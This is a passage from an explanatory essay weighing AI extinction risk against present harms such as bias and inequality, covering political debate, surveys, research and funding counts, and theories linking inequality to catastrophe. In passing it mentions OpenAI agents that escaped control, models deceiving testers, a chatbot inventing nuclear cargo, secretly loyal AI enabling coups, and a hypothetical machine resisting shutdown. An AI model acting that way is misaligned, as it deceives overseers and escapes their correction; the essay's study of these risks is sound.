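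Several of the critics' arguments do not depend on AI being weak. Robodebt ruined people's finances using simple division, and face recognition can send police to the wrong house without being intelligent. As models improve, their owners gain power over workers and customers, so complaints about companies that write their own rules become more serious. Critics are also right that the odds of extinction are guesses. No AI system acting outside human control has caused mass death or kept lasting control of anything important, and Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent is one researcher's judgement. The American editor Nathan Robinson asked how AI would kill everyone. Warnings often mention engineered viruses or captured weapons, but nobody has shown that such a plan would succeed.

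### A split on the left

The revived debate divided people who agree about nearly everything else. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* published at least four opposing articles on it in September 2026. Seymour's came out on September 16, and the next day Leigh Phillips answered the same criti-hype argument in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips granted that Silicon Valley had oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse and that earlier prophecies of doom had failed, but argued that a real danger can follow false alarms, as the wolf does in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Phillips also pointed to worried people with no AI product to sell, such as the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, who sees a risk to the banking system. Phillips urged unions and governments to confront the danger together, without treating whistleblowers as enemies.

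A week later, Branko Marcetic called the extinction debate largely beside the point in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), though he did not say that people should ignore rogue agents. He argued that AI is dangerous because it makes errors and people trust it anyway. His main example was a near-disaster described by a CNN source. An American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons parts. Military planes had taken off to support a boarding party before officials noticed the mistake. Marcetic also blamed military AI for mass civilian deaths in Gaza and in an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls.

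The case of the ship also makes it harder to separate present harm from catastrophe, because it involves both a false report, one of the most familiar faults of language models, and a possible clash between two nuclear powers, which could kill millions. Phillips and Marcetic disagree mainly about which danger to talk about first, and both want governments to restrain the companies. Garrison Lovely had already connected the two concerns in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), arguing that managing existential risks means taking on the industry's concentrated power.

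Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian known for defending a universal basic income, agreed for years with people who called AI a con. He thought young researchers who worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent, but says he changed his mind after comparing the two groups' predictions. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent sceptic, and found all but one wrong. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly.

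Bregman compares only one sceptic who was wrong with one forecaster who was right, and he chose them after the results were known. Kokotajlo correctly predicted what AI would be able to do, but that does not prove he is right that it will kill people. Still, anyone who relied on the sceptics' forecasts of an early plateau has good reason to stop doing so.

The split has reached Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressive members of the House, unveiled a bill on September 23 to ban superintelligence permanently. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the ban covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Developers would also have to pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department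 writes safety rules, and then get the department's approval before releasing such systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, as well as damage to democracy and the financial system, but he also makes the older complaint about corporate power. Casar objects to letting companies choose their own level of risk, which Roll Call quotes him as saying "is not how this works in any other industry". Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, so it is hard to describe it as a distraction from the companies' conduct or a gift to them.

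Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence has little chance of passing a Congress that Republicans control, and its wording may be too broad. It also covers "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive humans, which some existing models have shown in tests. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but would not endorse their ban. The computer scientist Cal Newport considers superintelligence a fairy tale but still wants governments to intervene, because he thinks the companies chasing it run reckless experiments and are too committed to the idea to stop by themselves.

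## Has worry about catastrophe crowded out present harms?

The distraction argument depends partly on the factual claim that warnings about catastrophe have taken something away from work on the harms AI does today, which might be public concern, research, money or legal protection. A loss of one need not mean a loss of the others. For example, people can worry about both kinds of harm even though a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. Growth in concern or funding for catastrophic risk doesn't prove the claim, because work on present harms must also have received less than it otherwise would have, which nobody can observe directly.

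### Does reading about extinction make people worry less about bias?

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

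One group of participants read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

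As expected, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
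|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some positive results by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that suggests distraction, just missed the usual threshold. The third experiment was larger, though, and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. People in all the groups also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

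These results count heavily against the idea that a frightening article about extinction pushes discrimination out of a reader's mind. They bear less on the distraction argument as critics usually make it. The participants answered within minutes of reading, so the experiments cannot show what years of such coverage do. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas an editor has one front page and a committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the finding about individuals but considers the questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation still open.

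A different kind of survey does force people to choose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The aim was to find which messages would move people to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

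Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for rules on AI. They write as members of the AI safety community, so they had no obvious reason to play down the appeal of its central warning. They also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the open letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

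A warning that persuaded so few people seems unlikely to have crowded out public concern about present harms. But inequality did poorly too. People picked it as least persuasive more often than most themes, although it appealed to those aged 25 to 34. Advocates would evidently struggle to make the public care about unequal harms even if nobody mentioned extinction. This evidence all predates September 2026, when news of OpenAI's escaped agents and Coxon's resignation reached a far larger audience, and public concern may have changed since.

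### What researchers publish

Research on AI safety has grown greatly. Silva and Oduro argue that the field protects a narrow idea of humanity, and they tested part of their case by counting papers. They collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics and society.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
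|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| AI safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |
| AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| AI ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 | 4.1 times |

Safety papers went from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Yet ethics papers also grew faster than the conferences did, from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. Their share may have dipped slightly of late, since the published totals imply that it averaged 6.4 per cent between 2021 and 2024. At the seven technical conferences, where the two kinds of paper compete most directly, ethics made up 4.2 per cent of papers in 2025, compared with an average of 4.1 per cent over the previous five years.

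So safety research seems to have grown alongside ethics research without displacing it. But the count can't rule out that ethics research would have grown even faster without the newer field, because some people who now write about safety might have written about discrimination instead.

Only 11 per cent of safety papers mention a harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race, six of them only as a dataset label, and none names black communities.

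Silva and Oduro's figures also give reason to doubt that fear of catastrophe drives the field. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, cover the four topics that bear most directly on catastrophe: controlling models that may resist, detecting scheming and deception, testing for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Nearly three-quarters of safety papers deal with how models work inside, how to attack them to find their weaknesses, or how to train them to behave as intended. Many people do this work because they fear catastrophe, but much of it would be useful to a company that only wanted a reliable chatbot.

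### How far to trust the count

A language model sorted the papers into ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, using only their titles and abstracts. A newer version of the model, given longer instructions, then reviewed the 8,374 candidates for ethics and safety. It discarded papers that mentioned ethics or safety only as a side note, and recorded whether each remaining abstract mentioned harm to people and how it treated race.

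Silva and Oduro checked the results by running another company's model on samples. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on which papers to keep in the first round and 85 per cent of the time on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people. One author then judged 131 labels where the models disagreed, and agreed with the original model in 96 cases. This is a reasonable check on the large differences, though nobody looked for mistakes that both models had made. The count would also miss a paper that discusses race only in its main text.

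The definitions are a more serious problem. Silva and Oduro took theirs from companies' frontier safety frameworks, because they wanted to study the idea of safety that now has power. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem. The experiments on prejudice against African American English would almost certainly count as ethics, whoever ran them. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions partly produce the contrast. They compared their results with an earlier, broader classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, and found that only 27 per cent of the papers it classed as safety met their narrower definition.

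The figures of 11 and 78 per cent have a similar weakness. An abstract that mentions only catastrophic risk does not count as mentioning harm to people. A paper on stopping terrorists from using AI to make a virus could therefore be classified as ignoring harm to people, even though it aims to prevent deaths.

The wording of the 254 papers that focus on race is better evidence, because the model recorded it separately from the class. Only three of those abstracts use the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm. This supports the claim that researchers treat racial harm as somebody else's subject. It doesn't show that safety research has reduced work on racial harm, which quadrupled.

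### Who pays for the work

The gap is widest in funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, in 2024 it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, and in 2025 it committed $351 million. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

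Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders and what each is likely to give. The figures add up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. What counts as AI safety funding is also loosely defined. The OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total, includes AI's effects on young people in its programme.

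On the other side, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, announced a joint initiative called Humanity AI in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation put its size at $500 million over five years. It covers democracy, education, culture, work and security, so only part of the money will go to discrimination or inequality. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the shared fund gave $8 million to its first 12 organisations in 2026 and set aside another $10 million for an open call. Coefficient Giving's biggest safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is 20 times what those 12 organisations received.

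The ratio between the annual totals is about 18 to 1, but this comparison is certainly too crude. It leaves out the ten foundations' other grants and the considerable research on present harms that universities and governments fund. Still, closing the gap would take a great deal of uncounted money.

Whether AI safety took this money from anyone else depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Coefficient Giving also funds causes such as global health and farm animal welfare, and says it is expanding those this year too. If Moskovitz and Tuna had never worried about AI, they would more probably have paid for malaria nets than for audits of hiring software. The foundations that had supported AI ethics don't seem to have withdrawn either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after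 months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Gebru's research institute also received an increase. Foundations may have planned those grants before the headlines appeared, but Humanity AI came more than two years after the headlines.

A funding gap this large could still draw people away from work on present harms, even if no donor cuts a grant. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to raise salaries and compete for talent, and young computer scientists and policy staff who could work in either field will see more jobs in safety. If enough of them choose safety, officials will hear from more people who know about runaway agents than people who know about credit scores. This is probably the most plausible form of crowding out, but there is no good measurement of it.

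### What lawmakers did after 2023

Interest in existential risk rose suddenly in the spring of 2023, which allows a rough test of whether warnings of catastrophe displaced other subjects in politics. That October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that the hypothetical danger was diverting money and lawmakers' attention. At the end of the month, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and Buolamwini called it quite comprehensive. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy in the same months.

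Public attention followed a similar course. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after that spring than just before it, and prominent critics such as Bender and Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed evidence of this sort and concluded that the distraction claim was largely unsupported. That conclusion goes a little far, because ChatGPT had just raised interest in AI generally. Attention to bias could have risen and still been lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction.

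The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 does fit the critics' account. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better places to deal with bias and job losses. This division of labour was defensible, provided that those processes did deal with them.

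California has addressed both catastrophic risks and present harms. On September 29, 2025, its governor signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they will manage catastrophic risks. Two days later, state rules took effect that apply employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools. Different bodies wrote the two sets of rules, which suggests that official attention is less fixed than proponents of the distraction argument assume.

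### Who cut the work on bias?

Governments have nevertheless cut work on fairness since then, most of all in Washington. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including the parts about dangerous models. In March, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave new instructions to scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) describes how NIST removed "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". NIST removed "AI safety" at the same time. Biometric Update traces the change to the president's campaign against "engineered social agendas" in AI.

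If fear of catastrophe had driven this, officials would have protected the institute that studied catastrophe. Instead, they removed references to that subject from the institute's paperwork, and Fortune (2025) reported that the institute was facing severe cuts.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science, followed in April. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reported that the first round of cancellations covered about 430 grants worth $328 million. One researcher who lost a grant had been studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. In a statement quoted by Eos, the NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that research whose benefits were limited to people with particular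 protected characteristics did not fit the agency's priorities, and neither did work on diversity programmes or misinformation.

Senator Ted Cruz had earlier published a list of 3,483 grants that he said promoted diversity programmes or "neo-Marxist" ideas. Education Week (2025) reports that slightly more than half of the grants the agency had cancelled by May were on it. The list carelessly included many projects that had nothing to do with the subject, and some plant research seems to have qualified because it used the word "biodiversity". None of this involved a judgement that rogue AI mattered more.

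In July 2025 Trump signed an order that stops federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias. According to Michigan Public (2025), the order counts critical race theory and programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion as such bias, and calls them "an existential threat to reliable AI". This uses the language of catastrophe to attack anti-discrimination policy, which is not what critics of AI safety had in mind. The 2026 credit rule, which cited another of Trump's orders, has the same political origin.

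Britain comes close to what the distraction argument predicts, because officials there ranked the dangers of AI and left bias out of the top group. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports the government's announcement that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on "the most serious risks posed by the technology". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent that he was deeply concerned.

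The timing and the wording both give reason to doubt that fear of catastrophe was the main cause. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had called for less regulation of AI, and both countries had refused to sign the summit's declaration. Pairing bias with freedom of speech also echoed American complaints about politically slanted AI. A government that wanted good relations with Trump had a motive to drop both words, whatever it thought about extinction.

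It is also unclear how much the institute gave up. Fortune (2025) reported that Kyle insisted its work would not change, and that its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If they were right, the announcement mostly described a choice officials had made in 2023, when worry about catastrophe was a large part of why they set up the institute. The distraction argument fits that earlier choice better than it fits any of the American cuts. But in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed the institute's priorities as including not only cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons but also fraud and child sexual abuse, which already have victims. The government had therefore not simply put future dangers ahead of present ones.

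## Can inequality make an AI catastrophe more likely or more severe?

Inequality and AI catastrophe might share causes, in which case work on one could reduce the other, even if the two compete for attention as the distraction argument claims. Inequality could weaken institutions until they fail in a crisis, or leave more people exposed to a disaster. It could also let the people who gain most from AI impose risks on everyone else, or take away ordinary people's power to object.

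### Many small harms and one shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk is the possibility that a series of smaller harms weakens society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing about extinction has been about decisive risks, while researchers usually classify the smaller harms as ethical issues.

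She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and constant surveillance have destroyed trust in the news and in governments. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars. Society might have survived any one of these harms alone, but each makes the next harder to contain.

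Some evidence supports the part about trust. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic and reported in *The Lancet* in 2022 that countries where people trusted each other and their government more had fewer infections. High-trust countries differ from others in many ways, so trust may not be the cause, but the correlation fits the idea that a society with little trust copes badly with a shock.

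Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted every economy. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but not that the damage would be permanent. Scientists had effective vaccines within a year, and the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019.

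The answer depends on whether damage builds up faster than people repair it. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, and a certain shock would break any society with fewer than 50. If AI does 5 units of damage a year and institutions repair 3, resilience falls to 40 after thirty years, and the society can no longer survive the shock. If institutions repair all 5, resilience stays at 100 however long the harms continue.

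Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like Kasirzadeh's leave out most of the ways societies repair harm. In these accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse and societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people organise, strike, vote and boycott. Kasirzadeh does allow for partial recoveries, but she assumes that a society becomes less able to correct itself as the harms mount, which is the point in dispute. Jedlička still sees a danger that conflict could start before the technology can do much harm, because he expects people to react to what they believe AI will do, as depositors can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money.

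Inequality could slow repair by reducing trust between groups. It could also speed repair up, because people who are losing out have the strongest reason to demand change, as British workers did when they built their unions.

### The same hazard, different death tolls

On January 12, 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti. Estimates of the death toll range from tens of thousands to more than 300,000. Six weeks later, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, which released about 500 times as much energy, killed roughly 525 people in Chile. The Haitian earthquake was shallower and closer to a crowded capital, but Chile also enforced building codes and had a state that could organise a rescue.

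Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply this way of thinking to existential risk. They borrow a formula from the study of disasters:

*risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure*

The hazard is the external danger, such as an earthquake or a virus. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage, and exposure is how far the two meet. Suppose someone uses AI to design a virus that infects 10 million people. It kills 100,000 of them if good hospitals keep the death rate at 1 per cent, and 300,000 if poor care lets the rate reach 3 per cent. Liu and his co-authors think that researchers have concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected "boring apocalypses", in which a fairly ordinary shock hits a badly weakened society.

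They also sort vulnerabilities by how people let them arise, much as McKeown did with injustices. Some exist because nobody has built a defence, such as a programme to deflect asteroids. Some come from careless choices, such as putting processors with the same security flaw into computers worldwide. Others are deliberate. Intelligence services, for example, keep quiet about flaws in critical software so they can use them against rivals, and an AI agent that finds such a flaw can use it too.

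Within a country, too, the same hazard kills some groups at higher rates than others. The Office for National Statistics found that between March and May 2020, the death rate from Covid-19 in the most deprived areas of England was more than double that in the least deprived, after allowing for age. Unequal vulnerability can also make an outbreak larger. Someone who has no sick pay and shares a bedroom is more likely to catch a virus and pass it on, including to people who are much better off.

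But this is better evidence about poverty and weak government than about inequality. Chile was one of the most unequal countries in the developed world in 2010, but its building codes still worked. A rich but unequal country may protect its poorest people better than a poor but equal one.

Liu and colleagues add that some hazards are so extreme that vulnerability hardly matters. Better hospitals would save nobody from a virus or a machine that killed every person it reached. Their formula therefore gives a strong reason to reduce inequality in health and housing if the most likely AI disasters are survivable, but a much weaker one if the most likely disaster is extinction.

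### Did inequality bring down earlier societies?

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, makes the bolder claim that inequality repeatedly helped to destroy earlier states. He calls large states ruled by force "Goliaths" because they look imposing but break easily. He argues that elites compete for status and take more from everyone else, and that when a drought or an invasion comes, rulers are too busy defending their own position to handle it.

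Wismayer reports in *Humanity's Endgame* that Kemp finds signs of growing inequality before almost every collapse he examines. One of his examples is Çatalhöyük, a settlement founded in what is now Turkey about 9,000 years ago. For about 1,000 years its people lived in houses of similar size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then house sizes began to diverge. The Gini index of inequality doubled in three centuries, and within a few more centuries the inhabitants had left.

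A pattern of this kind can mislead, because inequality may also have grown in societies that survived. In *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record*, Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of ancient settlements around the world. They measured inequality by differences in house size, and persistence by how long people had lived in each place relative to the regional average. More unequal settlements had lasted slightly longer. Lawrence and colleagues do not think inequality preserved them, because larger and more complex settlements tended to be both more unequal and longer-lived. They also found that inequality at a given moment was only very weakly related to how soon people left afterwards.

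This counts against any simple rule that unequal societies fall sooner. It doesn't directly test Kemp's theory, because a town can outlast the state that ruled it, as the city of Rome did. *The people's history of collapse*, a sympathetic review of the book, describes how the causes of collapse also changed with scale. People in early settlements rebelled against their rulers or walked away, while outside shocks more often brought down the later empires.

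The distribution of power may matter more than the distribution of wealth. Lawrence and colleagues cite research showing that cities in ancient Mexico and Central America lasted longer where government was more collective. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* cites evidence that settlements with more unequal political leadership lasted for slightly less time.

In *Remember David*, Smaje (2026) shares much of Kemp's distrust of rulers but objects that Kemp idealises early foragers and treats kings too much as robbers. If the first societies were less equal than Kemp believes, the contrast with later societies is smaller. Smaje still accepts Kemp's warning that single states now collapse less often while the risk of a global collapse has grown. Kemp also shows that many ordinary people benefited from earlier collapses. People around the Mediterranean, for instance, began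 to grow taller again after Rome declined. A farmer who escaped Roman taxes could keep farming, but a modern city dweller has no such alternative if electricity, food deliveries and medicine all stop.

### Who gains and who decides?

Inequality might also make a catastrophe more likely by separating the people who decide from the people who bear the risk. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it succeeds, its owner will gain something that she values as much as 5 per cent of her remaining life, while a worker will gain something worth 0.2 per cent of his. Each should accept only if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

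*owner: 0.99 × 5% − 1% = +3.95% of a life*

*worker: 0.99 × 0.2% − 1% = −0.80% of a life*

The owner accepts the project's risk and the worker would refuse it, although both would die in the same disaster. With one owner and 1,000 workers, the project causes ten expected deaths and produces gains worth about two lives, but it goes ahead if the owner alone decides.

The economist Charles Jones considered the same gamble for a society in which everyone shares the gains and the danger equally. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, advanced AI raises consumption by a rate *g* each year and brings a yearly chance *δ* of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as:

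*g ÷ δ > value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption*

For the average American, the right-hand side is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and people consume about $40,000 a year. If AI brings growth of 10 per cent and a 1 per cent risk, the left-hand side is 10, so society should go ahead for a while. If the risk is 2 per cent, the left-hand side is 5, so society should stop at once. Jones stresses that he made up these risks to illustrate the trade-off.

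How long society should keep using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones first supposes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, without limit. At a 1 per cent yearly risk, society should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. He then supposes that well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. In his main example of this kind, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have faced a 4 per cent risk.

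Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to take such gambles, because extra money does more for them. This seems to contradict the example of the owner and the worker. The table uses his formulas to show how large the effect is. For people at different levels of consumption, it gives the permanent rise in consumption that would justify a single 1 per cent chance of extinction.

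| Consumption compared with the US average | Well-being without a limit | Well-being with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| Average | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Twice | 7.0% | 15% |
| 100 times | 11% | no rise is enough |

If AI made everyone 10 per cent richer, the poorest person in the table would accept the risk on either assumption and the richest would refuse it. The owner is keener than the worker to take the risk only because she gains so much more. If well-being has no limit and she starts with 100 times the average consumption, a gain worth 5 per cent of her life means becoming about 70 per cent richer. For a worker with average earnings, a gain worth 0.2 per cent of their life means becoming about 1.2 per cent richer. If well-being has a ceiling, the owner is already so close to it that no amount of money could be worth 5 per cent of her life.

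Owners may gain more than money from AI. Jones finds that much larger risks become acceptable if AI also helps people to live longer, because extra years do not lose their value as extra dollars do. An owner with 40 years left who expects new treatments to add two more stands to gain 5 per cent more remaining life, while a worker who can't afford the treatments gains nothing from them. Owners may also want fame or power, or believe that a rival will take the same risk if they don't.

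Sharing the gains more fairly would not necessarily reduce the danger. If the worker's share were worth a little over 1 per cent of his life instead of 0.2 per cent, he would accept the project too, and the chance of killing everyone would still be 1 per cent. But giving him a vote while his share is still 0.2 per cent would stop the project.

Kemp proposes something like this vote. Before the first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945, some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Wismayer reports Kemp's view that a jury of 100 randomly chosen Americans would almost certainly have refused to allow the test. This is a guess, and a wartime jury might have cared more about ending the war with Japan. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) had earlier called for deliberative democratic processes in the study of catastrophe, because the people who define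 an acceptable risk also influence who has to live with it.

### When nobody needs your work

Governments and employers have listened to ordinary people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who could strike, refuse to pay or disobey orders. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this leverage, and that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system rebels.

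Their argument starts with the economy. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people, firms replace their workers and then their managers, since a firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. A state that collects its taxes from AI companies and runs its offices with AI has less reason to care what citizens want. AI also produces more and more of what people read and watch, so culture changes in ways nobody chose. No single breakthrough is needed, because ordinary competition could drive each step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, which ends with people who have lost their jobs unable to afford to survive.

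States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test, since they too can raise money without needing much from their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after following countries over much longer periods and finding that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that exist before the money arrives may therefore protect people even after their labour has lost its value.

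Jedlička's objection also applies here. People who see their jobs disappearing can still vote, and they have good reason to act while politicians need them. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that each step looks harmless enough, or benefits people enough, that they won't oppose it.

Inequality matters to this argument mainly through ownership. Suppose machines do all the work in two countries. In the first, every citizen owns an equal share of the machines, so people lose their wages but still have an income and can pay for lawyers, newspapers and political campaigns. In the second, 1 per cent of citizens own everything and the rest depend on the owners' generosity. The first country is safer from domination by a few. But its citizens might still leave every decision to AI managers because those managers earn the best returns. They too would then gradually lose control.

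### Coups without soldiers

This loss of leverage could also happen suddenly. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a plotter with sufficiently advanced AI would not need the cooperation of people like these commanders.

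Davidson and his co-authors see three dangers. AI systems that obey one leader could replace the soldiers and officials on whom even dictators now rely. Someone could secretly train a system to be loyal to them, and it might pass that loyalty on to later systems. A few senior people in a company or government could have sole access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the people most likely to attempt a coup, and think one could happen even in an established democracy.

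A coup need not harm everyone, but it could permanently deprive most people of any say over their future, which would make it an existential catastrophe by many definitions. This risk is more closely linked to inequality than any other, because a plotter gains an advantage only if other people lack comparable AI. But the inequality that matters is in access to the best systems. A country with a small income gap could still let one official control its military AI.

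The scenario also requires AI that is extremely capable and reliably obeys the plotter. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the attempt could itself cause humans to lose control. The plotter would have to trust AI systems with force and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power it had seized. But an AI that handed power to the plotter would have shown that it obeyed at least one person.

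### Catastrophe in an equal society

The best-known accounts of how people might lose control of AI do not depend on inequality. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, somebody gives a superintelligent machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Such a goal is possible according to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including a pointless one. Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, help achieve many different goals. The machine therefore resists anyone who tries to stop it and turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

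This argument doesn't depend on who owns the paperclip factory. A cooperative whose members had equal pay and equal votes could also give its machine the wrong goal and be unable to correct it. An equal society might even build such a machine sooner, if good schools for everyone produced more engineers.

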